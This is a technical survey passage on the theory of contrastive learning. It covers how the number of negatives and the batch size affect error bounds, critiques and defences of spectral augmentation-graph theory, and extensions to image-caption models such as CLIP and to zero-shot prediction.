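Arora and colleagues also gave a reason, unrelated to sample size, why more negatives might hurt. Some negatives belong to the anchor's own class, and pushing them away spreads the class out. In their bound, the weight on this within-class spread grows roughly as m divided by the number of classes. In their experiments on images and Wikipedia sentences, extra negatives stopped helping after a point.

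### Inner and outer error

In their paper on statistical consistency, Li and colleagues instead compare the training loss with the loss that contrasts each anchor with the whole population of negatives. The difference has two parts. The outer error comes from having only n positive pairs and shrinks like 1/√n. The inner error comes from having only m negatives, and its rate depends on whether the anchors share them.

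With separate negatives for each anchor, the inner error is a bias. It shrinks like 1/m, which Li and colleagues prove by rewriting the logarithm as a minimisation:

τ log E exp(d/τ) = min over μ of ( μ − τ + τ E exp((d − μ)/τ) )

where d is a negative's score minus the partner's score. Using m negatives in place of the population amounts to fitting the single number μ to m data points. Swapping one negative moves the fitted μ by an amount of order 1/m, and because the function being minimised is strongly convex, the resulting error in the loss is also of order 1/m. Each anchor's loss still fluctuates by about 1/√m, but the fluctuations are independent and average out over the anchors.

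With shared negatives they do not average out. An unusual set of negatives distorts the loss of every anchor at once, and the bound on the inner error is of order 1/√m. The totals are

- separate negatives: 1/m + 1/√n
- shared negatives: 1/√m + 1/√n

Both guarantees improve with m until the inner error is smaller than the outer one, after which only more positive pairs help. Going by the rates alone, this happens near m = √n for separate negatives and near m = n for shared ones. For 14 million pairs, √n is about 3,700. In the paper's CLIP experiments, the turning point lay between √n and n, closer to n.

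Two assumptions limit how closely these results match practice. The result for separate negatives assumes training with relevance labels, so every negative is irrelevant, although the 1/m argument does not depend on that. The result for shared negatives assumes that they are independent of the positive pairs, but in a real batch one anchor's negative is another anchor's positive.

Whiteley gets the same combination, 1/m + 1/√n, for InfoNCE with separate negatives and unit-length embeddings. The 1/m comes from a Taylor expansion of the logarithm, whose first-order term averages to zero. His outer error depends on an average over the negatives, whereas the method of Lei and colleagues uses a maximum, so his bound stabilizes as m grows even if the inputs are unbounded. The embedding dimension does not appear in his bound, whereas the spectral bound contains k².

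For retrieval, the calibration inequality bounds the ranking shortfall in terms of the square root of the excess risk. An excess risk of order 1/√n therefore gives a bound of order n^(−1/4), and halving this bound takes 16 times as much data.

### Minibatch bias

Batch size also affects the two losses differently because of the inner error. The spectral loss is an average of terms that each involve one pair, so any batch of two or more photographs gives an unbiased estimate of it. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) call such losses independently additive in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*.

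InfoNCE takes the logarithm of a sum over the batch, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. In the four-view example, the best one-dimensional InfoNCE score makes exp(s/τ) equal to 3 for a negative from the anchor's class and 1/3 for one from the other class. The logarithm of the population average, 5/3, is 0.51. With one negative per anchor, the logarithm of the sampled average is 0 on average. With two it is 0.26, and with 100 it is only about 0.003 below the population value.

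More training steps do not remove this bias. *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (2024) points out that the minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected minibatch loss, but that loss depends on the batch size, even after subtracting the natural constant. The dependence disappears only in the limit of large batches.

The bias does not change InfoNCE's target, which is the same for every m as long as the partner stays among the candidates. The number of negatives does change how heavily the loss weighs different errors, so it can affect which approximation a network with limited k learns. Decoupled contrastive learning leaves the partner out of the denominator, so its target is no longer guaranteed to be the same for every m. With a single negative, its loss is the average negative score minus the average positive score, which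 unbounded scores can lower without limit.

An unbiased loss can still be noisy, but in Guo and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, small batches reduced the spectral loss's accuracy only slightly. Training with InfoNCE-type losses can be improved without large batches. Lee and colleagues show that training on small batches separates the negatives within a batch more than those in different batches, which increases the variance of the negative scores. Adding a penalty on that variance improved small-batch training. Li and colleagues trained their CLIP models with a method that targets the loss over the whole set of negatives but loads only a minibatch at each step.

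### The size of the constants

The rates leave out factors that depend exponentially on 1/τ. In the bounds of Li and colleagues, the inner error carries a factor of exp(4B/τ) for shared negatives and exp(8B/τ) for separate ones, where B is the largest possible score. Unit-length embeddings give B = 1, so at τ = 0.01, the lowest temperature CLIP allows, exp(4B/τ) is e⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁴. The bound still gives a rate in m, but it is too large to be a useful numerical limit on the error.

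The factor also undermines the prediction that extra negatives stop helping once m is near n. It multiplies the inner error but enters the outer error only through a logarithm or not at all. For shared negatives at τ = 0.5, the two terms balance when m is millions of times larger than n, so the bound, taken literally, implies that extra negatives help far beyond m = n. The turning point near n follows only if the true constants are of similar size, which the theorem does not establish.

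Whiteley's factor for the inner error is smaller, (e^(2/τ) − 1)²/8, and a short argument improves on it. Let Y be exp(s/τ) for a random negative, which lies between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ), and let Ȳ be the average of m such values. Since log t ≤ t − 1, the bias is at most E[E[Y]/Ȳ − 1], which equals E[(Ȳ − E[Y])²/(Ȳ E[Y])]. Bounding the variance of Y by its range then gives

bias ≤ (e^(2/τ) − 1)/m.

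For unit-length embeddings, the bias (in the loss without the factor of τ) is at most 2/τ, so a bound is informative only when it is below 2/τ. The table gives the number of negatives each bound needs to fall below that value. The column for shared negatives ignores the size of the network, and including it would raise the numbers further.

| Temperature τ | Li and colleagues, shared | Li and colleagues, separate | Whiteley | Short argument |
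|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 million | 4 million | 90 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 10³⁴ | 5 × 10³³ | 10¹⁵ | 24 million |
| 0.07 | 10⁴⁹ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ | 3 × 10²² | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 7 × 10³⁴⁶ | 3 × 10³⁴⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 4 × 10⁸⁴ |

At τ = 0.5 with SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, Whiteley's bound on the bias is 0.02 and the shorter bound is 0.003, so both are useful. None of the bounds is useful at CLIP's final temperature.

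Better proofs cannot remove the exponential dependence on 1/τ in the worst case. Suppose a fraction e^(−2/τ) of all items score 1 with the anchor and the rest score −1. The rare items supply half of the average of exp(s/τ). At τ = 0.1 they make up one item in 485 million, so an ordinary batch almost always misses them and underestimates the logarithm by log 2 = 0.69. Whiteley also constructs an example in which the exponential dependence persists as m grows.

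Real scores may be far from this worst case. If the scores of random pairs followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.03, the bias at τ = 0.01 would be roughly (e⁹ − 1)/(2m), or about 0.12 with CLIP's 32,767 negatives. At a standard deviation of 0.05, e⁹ becomes e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, and the approximation no longer holds. So whether a bound based on the measured spread of the scores is informative could depend on the model.

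The outer error has large constants too. In Whiteley's bound, the complexity term at τ = 0.5 is at least 384 √(d/n) for a network with d weights, unless the weights can barely move from their starting values. With 25 million weights, reducing this term to 1 takes about 4 × 10¹² training tuples. Whiteley acknowledges that the explicit dependence on d could make the bound vacuous for large networks, and suggests that complexity measures based on the size of the weights rather than their number might help.

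## How much of the result comes from the network and not the loss?

The guarantees so far assume that the network is not too flexible for the amount of data and that it can represent a minimiser of the population loss. They do not take into account which minimiser training will find. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* argues that this omission makes the guarantees vacuous when views of different photographs hardly overlap. An encoder can then have the lowest possible loss and still be useless for classification.

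### Ties at the top of the spectrum

Suppose only four photographs exist, two of dogs (D1, D2) and two of cats (C1, C2), and no two of them share a view. The augmentation graph falls into four pieces, so T has four eigenvalues equal to 1, and any function that is constant on each photograph is an eigenfunction. With k = 2, both of these embeddings reach the lowest spectral loss, −2:

| Photograph | Embedding f | Embedding g |
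|---|---|---|
| D1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| D2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| C1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| C2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Under both f and g, partners score 2, while independent pairs score 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the loss is −2 × 2 + 2 = −2. A probe on f classifies every photograph correctly, but under g each dog shares its embedding with a cat, so every probe gets half the photographs wrong. The only difference between f and g is that D2 and C1 have swapped embeddings. If photographs are equally common, such a swap leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so InfoNCE also has the same value for f and g.

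Saunshi and colleagues prove a general version for N equally common photographs that share no views and are split evenly into two classes. For any encoder, there is another whose loss is no higher and whose probe error is at least 1/2 minus a term of order √(k log N / N).

Shuffling the embeddings among the points at random makes the labels random relative to the embeddings. A probe on 128 features can produce only about 2^1,820 of the 2^1,000,000 possible labellings of a million points, so by a standard concentration bound, the best probe reaches at most about 53% accuracy for nearly every shuffle. Any guarantee that uses only the augmentations, the labels, k and the loss value must therefore allow an error close to 1/2. The eigenvalue bound allows this because it divides by 1 − γₖ₊₁, which is zero here.

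The eigenvalue bound remains weak when views of different photographs overlap only a little. If a classifier can identify the photograph a view came from with error rate e, then 1 − γₖ₊₁ is at most 2e/(1 − k/N). To estimate e, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had produced a view. It was right on more than 99.5% of new views of those photographs, so 1 − γₖ₊₁ is at most about 0.01 for k = 128. The bound could then guarantee an error below 10% only if fewer than about one positive pair in 2,000 had different labels.

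However, this test covers only 5,000 photographs. It cannot rule out that a chain of photographs nobody has taken connects two CIFAR-10 dogs in the population graph.

### Same augmentations, different networks

Saunshi and colleagues avoid this objection with data constructed so that views of different inputs never overlap. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. Augmentation multiplies all the other entries by one random factor between 0 and 1. This preserves their signs, so the original string can be recovered from any view.

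| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to succeed | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to fail | 4.939 | 50% |
| Multi-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Multi-layer network, penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the three trained encoders, the linear one has the worst loss and the best accuracy. The penalty on large weights adds 15 points of accuracy while barely changing the loss. The eigenvalues explain why the linear encoder succeeds. The first few entries never change within a pair, so they have eigenvalue 1. For any other entry, the average product across a pair is 1/4 and the mean square is 1/3, so its eigenvalue among linear functions is 0.75. For a linear encoder, the loss therefore favors the first few entries, which determine the label. A flexible network can also compute signs, and every function of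 the signs has eigenvalue 1, so the loss no longer favors the functions that determine the label over the many others.

On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's full set of augmentations, three architectures behaved similarly: ResNet-18, a vision transformer (ViT), and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. They diverged when Saunshi and colleagues removed random cropping. The team then added a few pseudorandom pixels to every view of an image that identified the image. The ViT and the Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet did not use the added pixels and classified well. Overlap between views of different images cannot explain the ResNet's accuracy, because the added pixels removed any overlap.

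A slightly modified ResNet, trained adversarially with the full augmentations, also reached a low loss but had poor accuracy, so a low loss does not guarantee a good embedding even in the standard setting. But this bad encoder was produced deliberately, and ordinary training of three different architectures did not produce one.

The pattern also appeared in text. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, an encoder that averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy under all four augmentations that Saunshi and colleagues tried. When the augmentation deleted a random 30% of the words, a transformer reached a very low loss but failed to classify the topics. When each view was either the first or the second half of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed. Allowing the full article as a third possible view fixed both, which no overlap theory predicts, because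 this change makes overlap between articles less likely.

### Eigenfunctions that a network can express

HaoChen and Ma accept this criticism in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* and change the theory so that the loss is minimised only over functions the network can express. The graph may have a huge number of disconnected clusters, but only the number that the network can separate matters.

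Take a division of the views into k clusters that the network can represent exactly. For each cluster and each function g the network can express, compare how much g changes within a positive pair with how much it changes between two random members of the cluster. Let β be the smallest value of this ratio. If the network can split a cluster cleanly, β is 0. If the clusters are equally large and positive pairs rarely cross between them, a linear head has a squared error of at most about

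(probability that a positive pair crosses clusters) / β.

With ten clusters, 1% of pairs crossing and β = 0.5, the exact bound is 0.022.

A second theorem replaces clusters with eigenfunctions and needs fewer dimensions. In a variant of the sign example, augmentation leaves s of the d entries unchanged, and a linear encoder with k = s dimensions solves the task with zero error. If the encoder is unrestricted, some minimiser of the loss does no better than a constant prediction unless k exceeds 2^(d−1), which is about 560 trillion for d = 50. Convolution can also reduce the dimension needed. If the label depends on a patch of s entries that can appear anywhere in the input, a convolutional network needs k = 2^s, while a fully connected one can fail at any k below d × 2^(s−1). For s = 5 and d = 1,000, these values are 32 and 16,000.

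HaoChen and Ma then estimated how well real networks can divide CIFAR-10. They trained each network to produce k uncorrelated features of equal variance that change as little as possible between the two images in a positive pair. The table gives the average squared change per feature, which is 2(1 − γ) for an eigenfunction.

| k | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
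| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

They take the rise down each column as a sign that these networks cannot split the data into hundreds of clean clusters. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the average must grow with k for any class of functions when the best features come first. The size of the numbers is stronger evidence. If views identify their photographs as reliably as in the test of Saunshi and colleagues, an unrestricted encoder could reach about 0.02 at k = 300, and the networks' values are at least 17 times higher. The experiment does not show whether the networks cannot express the cleaner splits or their training did not find them.

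The theorems also require k to equal the number of clusters or eigenfunctions that the network can express, which nobody knows in advance. HaoChen and Ma warn that if k is larger, the extra dimensions can add wrong features and even displace right ones. Their analysis covers a loss related to the spectral loss, but not InfoNCE or the optimiser.

### Theories that rely on overlap

Other replies keep the network out of the theory and put the burden on the augmentations. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, treat the density ratio as a kernel. They observe that earlier extensions of the spectral theory, including one by Cabannes and colleagues (2023), still had to deal with the class of networks. Their own bounds hold for an encoder of any architecture and size. In place of the network's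 complexity they use two quantities:

- The augmentation complexity κ measures how distinctive one photograph's views are. Its square is the largest value, over photographs, of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between that photograph's views and all views.
- The trace gap measures how far the encoder is from the top eigenspace.

In the counterexample, where N equally common photographs share no views, κ² is N, and the trace gap of even the best k-dimensional encoder is γₖ₊₁ = 1, the same as for an encoder that outputs only a constant. So these bounds avoid assumptions about the network only where views overlap, and even there the network affects them through the trace gap. The bounds do provide a way to compare augmentations. In tests with masking, which hides parts of the input, Zhai and colleagues found that stronger masking lowered κ and narrowed the gap between training and test error.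 Too much masking hurt training performance, so test performance was best at an intermediate strength.

The augmentation-overlap theory of Zhang and colleagues works directly with InfoNCE. Here the nodes of the graph are photographs, and an edge joins two that share a view. The theory assumes that each class forms a connected graph. If partners always have embeddings within a distance ε of each other, then a short path between two dogs keeps their embeddings close, however different the photographs look. With D the largest radius of any class's graph, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of the averages-based classifier exceeds the contrastive loss by at most

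2Dε + 4√(label disagreement) + e/√m,

where e is 2.718 and both losses use averages in place of sums. With D = 2, ε = 0.1, a label disagreement of 0.01 and SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, the three terms are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.02. For ten classes and unit-length embeddings without a temperature, the best classifier loss is only 0.93 below that of a constant encoder, so a gap of 0.82 leaves little room for a guarantee. Also, ε must hold for every positive pair, and minimising InfoNCE does not in general make ε small. In the four-view example with classes A and B, the best three-dimensional encoder keeps A1 and A2 apart although they often occur as partners.

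### Measuring overlap in real data

Zhang and colleagues also measured overlap on CIFAR-10. They made 20 random crops of each test image and drew an edge between two images when a pretrained network gave a crop of one nearly the same embedding as a crop of the other.

| Share of the image that a crop keeps | Linear accuracy | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | most images isolated |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
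| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

With ten equal classes, random edges would join different classes about 90% of the time, so the smallest crops leave almost no class information in the graph. The pattern fits the theory, but the measurement is partly circular because it uses a pretrained network to match crops, and such a network already groups images by class. Two crops that the network matches may have very different pixels.

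Zhang and colleagues used this idea to score trained encoders without labels. They measured the share of views that lie closer to a view of another photograph than to the farthest view of the same photograph, and compared that share before and after training. Across types and strengths of augmentation, the score rose and fell with linear accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn first from unlabelled images of two kinds, such as sketches and photographs, and then from labels for the sketches only. They measured the connections between groups of images and then tried to change them. If a positive pair is more likely to differ only in class, or only in kind, than in both, the class feature and the kind feature both have larger eigenvalues than the feature that combines them. With k = 3, the embedding then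 keeps the constant, class and kind features, and a probe trained on sketches also works on photographs. If the combined feature replaced the class feature, the same probe would get every photograph wrong.

To test the condition, they estimated connection strength from classifier errors on augmented images, as Hamidieh and colleagues later did. The errors, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Groups differ in class | Groups differ in kind | Groups differ in both |
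|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 21.43 | 36.58 | 19.55 |
| DomainNet | 32.88 | 27.36 | 25.12 |

The condition holds in both rows, though by only about two points in the closer one. On DomainNet, ratios of these estimates accounted for 78% of the variance in accuracy on the unlabelled kind of image, but across only 12 pairs of image kinds. Shen and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. When they pretrained on subsets chosen to make the connections unfavourable, accuracy fell by 4% to 16% compared with random subsets of the same size.

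These error rates of 20% to 37% are compatible with the 99.5% accuracy that Saunshi and colleagues found, because recognising a crop of a photograph seen in training is much easier than classifying a crop in general. The quantity in the theory lies between the two results. The 99.5% accuracy shows that the graph on a dataset is almost disconnected, while the error rates suggest that the population graph has real edges, at least for a neural network.

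### Can a network express the spectral solution?

The original theory assumed that the network can represent a minimiser of the loss. Li and Neuman (2025), in *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, replace this assumption with a proof for one type of data. In their setting, the originals lie on a smooth, connected q-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, and augmentation adds Gaussian noise. The graph's nodes are n sampled views, and its edge weights are averages over the whole population of originals.

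As n grows, the graph's eigenvectors approach the eigenfunctions of a Laplace-Beltrami operator, which extends the ordinary Laplacian to curved surfaces. These functions are smooth, so a network can approximate them with depth that grows only logarithmically with n and width that grows roughly as n^(q/(q+4)).

The rates are slow when q is large. With q = 20 and a million views, the width is about 100,000, ignoring constants. The error shrinks like n^(−1/24), so halving it takes about 17 million times as much data. Li and Neuman simulated 4,000 points on a dumbbell-shaped surface. With the noise and edge settings their theorem recommends, the first nontrivial eigenvector located the narrow bridge between the two halves. It did not locate the bridge when they used the same noise level to generate views and weight edges, as in the framework of HaoChen and colleagues.

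The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training finds it. Random crops are very different from the added noise in the theory. The theory also assumes one connected surface, which excludes the disconnected graphs on which the criticism is based.

### What gradient descent finds

Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, ask why simple augmentations work on photographs and why pretraining on pure noise also helps. They assume that image statistics are the same at every position, and they replace InfoNCE with a loss that equals it, up to a constant, when the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. For crops that wrap around the image edges, changes of brightness and contrast, and an idealised blur, they find an exact optimum. The optimal encoder measures the image's power at each of k spatial frequencies and divides each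 value by its average over the dataset. This partial whitening keeps some frequencies and gives them equal variance. A network with one layer of sinusoidal filters can compute it.

Any k frequencies below the blur's cut-off give an equally low loss, apart from the overall brightness. So natural images produce the same kind of tie as the four photographs, and the loss doesn't favour frequencies that help recognition. Adding noise to the crops breaks the tie. Whitening favours frequencies with little power, while robustness to noise favours those with a lot, so the best compromise is in the middle range.

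Networks of this form, trained by gradient descent with 256 filters and 32 outputs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six synthetic datasets, learned filters that were sinusoids or sums of a few sinusoids. This happened under a wide range of augmentations, and even with no augmentation. The path of gradient descent also influences which of the tied minima a network reaches.

Training improved nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 well beyond that of random filters. But for most augmentations, a simple baseline did about as well without using positive pairs. It projected each image onto its 32 leading principal components and rescaled them. So in these small networks, most of the benefit came from whitening and not from learning to ignore the augmentations. The exception, which matters for practice, was state-of-the-art augmentations, with crops of random size and shape, flips and nonlinear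 colour changes. Under these, the filters became localised and captured more than whitening. The theory does not cover that case, and Torralba and Weiss acknowledge that their networks are far from the state of the art.

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, set a stronger goal than recovering a useful subspace. They assume that each image comes from a hidden point on a sphere and want the embedding to recover the distances between these points. Their diversity condition requires that any anchor's partner can fall anywhere on the sphere. In their model, this condition holds when partners follow a bell-shaped distribution around the anchor, and every minimiser of InfoNCE then recovers the sphere up to rotation or reflection.

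If augmentation always leaves one hidden coordinate unchanged, the condition fails, and some distorted map has a strictly lower loss than every rotation. One such map slightly shrinks the coordinates that vary. This brings the two embeddings in each positive pair closer together, which lowers the loss much more than the less even spread of the embeddings raises it. Every function of the fixed coordinate has eigenvalue 1, so this is a continuous version of the disconnected graph.

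The experiments tested five ways of turning hidden points into observations. When the sampling condition held, a generic network recovered the hidden coordinates with R² of at least 0.99. With one coordinate fixed, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 in four cases and to 0.72 in the fifth. Encoders designed to invert the generating process raised it to at least 0.88 in the four cases where such an encoder was available. Because those encoders had most of the solution built in, this shows that architecture can make up for poor sampling, but not that ordinary architectures do.

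On CIFAR-10, Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared a ResNet-18, a ViT and a fully connected network, each with about 11 million weights. The ResNet performed best and the fully connected network worst under every set of augmentations. The gap widened when they removed cropping, which matches the earlier result of Saunshi and colleagues. Their diversity condition conflicts with the spectral guarantee. If partners never change class, the label disagreement is zero, which is ideal for a probe. But then no partner can reach the region of another class, so an embedding can be excellent for classification and poor at recovering hidden distances.

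The best augmentations also depend on the network. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) fixes a target embedding and derives the augmentations that make it optimal. Different architectures needed noticeably different augmentations to reach the same embedding.

### How far each side gets

Saunshi and colleagues proved their criticism as a theorem, and none of the replies refutes it. Each reply excludes the counterexample by assuming a limited class of networks, connected classes, or a single smooth surface. HaoChen and Ma have the most direct answer, because their theory predicts when a weaker network should beat a stronger one, and the sign example supports this prediction. For real image networks, they still have only indirect evidence that the eigenfunctions the network can express match object classes.

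Overlap between views clearly matters, since Shen and colleagues lowered accuracy by changing it, but it is not necessary, since the ResNet classified well on images whose views could not overlap. For standard augmentations, no one has measured how much of the result comes from the loss and how much from the network. Three architectures agree with these augmentations, which suggests that the augmentations account for much of the result. But adversarial training produced a bad encoder, which shows that ordinary training also contributes something that no bound on the loss captures.

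## How does the theory carry over to images paired with text?

The matrix of pair frequencies now has a row for every possible image and a column for every possible caption, so it is no longer symmetric, or even square. The two encoders therefore learn its left and right singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. The guarantees for linear probes carry over almost unchanged. Zero-shot classification needs a different argument because it uses no labelled images.

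### Three images and two captions

Suppose 40 image-caption pairs split as follows.

| | "a dog" | "a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| poodle photo | 9 | 1 |
| bulldog photo | 9 | 1 |
| cat photo | 2 | 18 |

The cat photo makes up half of the images, each dog photo a quarter, and each caption half of the captions. The density ratio is 1.8 when the caption names the right animal and 0.2 when it does not. Dividing each joint probability by √(p(x)p(x')) gives the normalised co-occurrence matrix:

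| | "a dog" | "a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| poodle photo | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| bulldog photo | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| cat photo | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This matrix describes a bipartite graph, in which every edge joins an image to a caption. Its singular values are 1 and 0.8. Dividing the singular vectors by √p gives constant functions for the value 1. For 0.8, it gives (1, 1, −1) on the images and (1, −1) on the captions. The score 1 + 0.8 × (image value) × (caption value) is 1.8 for matching pairs and 0.2 for the others, so two dimensions reproduce the density ratio exactly.

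A third dimension would add nothing, because a matrix with two columns has at most two nonzero singular values. The poodle and the bulldog get the same embedding, so no probe can separate them. The captions determine which differences between images the embeddings preserve, as the augmentations do in SimCLR.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, prove the general result for the two-encoder spectral loss, which scores a pair by f(x)ᵀh(x'), where f is the image encoder and h the text encoder. The proof is the earlier one with a rectangular matrix. The best encoders are, up to a shared rotation,

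f(x) = (d₁φ₁(x), …, d_kφ_k(x)) and h(x') = (σ₁ψ₁(x')/d₁, …, σ_kψ_k(x')/d_k),

where φᵢ and ψᵢ are the singular functions and the dᵢ can be any nonzero numbers. A shared encoder has no such freedom, because its scale must be √γᵢ. In the example, the image encoder could return (1, 0.1) for dogs and (1, −0.1) for the cat, provided that the text encoder returned (1, 8) and (1, −8). The scores between images and captions would not change, and neither would the best probe. But distances between images would shrink, so the loss alone does not determine how well a nearest-neighbour search among images works. The theorem also does not cover CLIP's own loss, InfoNCE, whose target is the PMI operator.

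### The probe bound

Zhang and colleagues bound the probe error, for images or for captions, by a constant times

α / (1 − σ²ₖ₊₁)

plus an estimation term that shrinks with the number of pairs. Here α is the labelling error, the probability that an image and its caption belong to different classes. The singular value appears squared because comparing two images takes two steps, from an image to a caption and from the caption to another image. The estimation term contains a gap between squared singular values, so it has the same weakness with ties as the bound of HaoChen and colleagues.

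In the example, α is 0.1. Before the constant, the bound is 0.1/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.28 with k = 1 and 0.1 with k = 2, although the best probe makes no mistakes with k = 2.

Lowering either quantity should improve a dataset. Accurate captions lower α. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that one pair from MS-COCO, whose captions people wrote for the dataset, is as useful as five from YFCC, whose captions are unfiltered titles from Flickr. More varied pairs connect more images and lower σₖ₊₁, which is how they explain why it helps to mask parts of images or have a language model rewrite captions. They proposed both explanations after the results were known, and did not measure either quantity for those datasets.

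### The image graph that captions induce

The matrix also determines which images the training treats as similar. Draw a caption at random, then draw two images independently from those that the caption accompanies. The resulting pair has probability

p_T(x, x̃) = E[ p(x|x') p(x̃|x') ],

with the average over captions x'. This is the formula for the augmentation graph with a caption in place of the original photograph. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best image encoder for the two-encoder loss spans the same features as the best encoder for the ordinary spectral loss on these image pairs.

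In the example, the poodle pairs with the bulldog 1.64 times as often as chance, the same ratio as with itself. Either dog pairs with the cat 0.36 times as often as chance. Cropping and recolouring would almost never turn a poodle into a bulldog, but a shared caption links them directly.

Two photographs are linked only if one caption could plausibly accompany both. A title such as "Rex at the lake, summer 2014" fits very few images, and a matrix full of such captions has many singular values near 1. The bound is then as weak as it is for photographs whose views never overlap, and the text encoder must connect the photographs by giving similar captions similar embeddings.

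To compare the two kinds of pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and SimCLR with the same architecture on 15 million YFCC images. They embedded 1,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and used the learned similarities to estimate the pair probabilities.

| Estimated from the embeddings | CLIP | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 0.601 | 0.846 |
| Average similarity within a class | 1.322 | 1.072 |

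CLIP does better on both numbers, but they measure the trained encoders rather than the training pairs. Two random images from ten equal classes belong to different classes about 90% of the time, so SimCLR's 0.846 is close to chance. Two crops of one photograph surely differ in class much less often. The comparison mostly confirms that CLIP's embeddings group these classes better, but it doesn't establish that the pairs are the reason.

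Their second experiment trains SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using a pretrained CLIP model to choose which images to pull together or push apart.

| Change to SimCLR | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 61.2% |
| add each image's nearest CLIP neighbour in the batch as a positive | 67.4% |
| drop positive pairs that CLIP suggests show different objects | 61.8% |
| drop the negatives most similar to the anchor | 61.4% |
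| drop the negatives least similar to the anchor | 62.3% |

Adding positives that connect different photographs gave ten times the gain of removing bad positives. This fits the idea that SimCLR mainly lacks connections between images. It is weaker evidence about language, because the CLIP model had already learned from far more data than SimCLR saw. Neighbours chosen by an image-only model might have helped as much, but the experiment did not include them.

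### Zero-shot prediction passes through text

In zero-shot classification, the text encoder supplies the class weights, so a theorem about the best possible probe does not apply. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, describe the prediction as two steps. Pretraining provides the probabilities of the captions that an image x might have. The prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", provide t(x'), the probability that a caption x' belongs to class A. The indirect predictor combines them:

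E[ t(x') | x ].

The direct predictor is the true probability of class A given the image, which a supervised classifier with unlimited labels would learn.

The usual zero-shot rule approximates the indirect predictor. When the prompts have the same distribution as the pretraining captions, E[t(x')|x] equals the frequency of class A times the average density ratio between x and the prompts for A. For the poodle photo in the example and the prompt "a dog", this product is ½ × 1.8 = 0.9.

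When each class has several prompts, the choice of loss can change the prediction. Scores trained with the spectral loss estimate the density ratio r, so averaging them over a class's prompts averages density ratios. InfoNCE scores estimate log r, so averaging them averages logarithms. Suppose an image has ratios of 4 and 0.1 with the two prompts for class A, and a ratio of 1 with both prompts for class B. The average ratio is higher for A (2.05 against 1), but the average natural logarithm is higher for B (0 against −0.46).

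The main theorem of Mehta and Harchaoui bounds the mean squared gap between the direct and indirect predictors by a constant times the sum of two terms:

- the prompt bias, which is the mean squared difference between t(x') and the true probability of class A given the caption;
- the residual dependence, which measures how strongly image and label still depend on each other once the caption is known.

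The proof gets from one predictor to the other in two steps. The direct predictor equals the average, over the captions x' that x might have, of the probability of class A given both x and x'. Dropping x from that probability adds an error of at most the residual dependence. Replacing the result with t(x') adds at most the prompt bias. The proof assumes that images in the new task would receive captions with the same probabilities as in pretraining.

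The residual dependence matters, for example, when the task is to separate poodles from bulldogs but the captions only use the word "dog". The image still determines the breed, but no wording of the prompt can recover it because the captions never recorded it. An ambiguous class name such as "crane" causes a different problem, prompt bias.

The two errors can also cancel. When the example's task is to tell dogs from cats, the unbiased value of t("a dog") is 0.9, because a tenth of the images with that caption are cats. The indirect predictor is then 0.82 for dogs and 0.18 for the cat, and its squared gap from the direct predictor is 0.032. Setting t("a dog") to 1, as if every image with that caption were a dog, is biased. But the indirect predictor is then 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for the cat, and the squared gap falls to 0.01.

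The bound is very loose here. Mehta and Harchaoui measure the residual dependence with a chi-squared divergence, conditional on the caption. If the image determines the label, this divergence is one less than the number of classes the caption leaves possible. It is 1 in the example, and would still be 1 if only one caption in a thousand were wrong. The mean squared change from dropping x, which is 0.09 in the example, is a better measure because it goes to zero as the captions become accurate.

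### Experiments with prompts

Mehta and Harchaoui first simulated two classes of Gaussian data in which they could adjust the residual dependence without changing how well the image predicts the label. As the dependence fell, the indirect predictor and trained CLIP and VICReg models all came closer to the direct predictor's accuracy.
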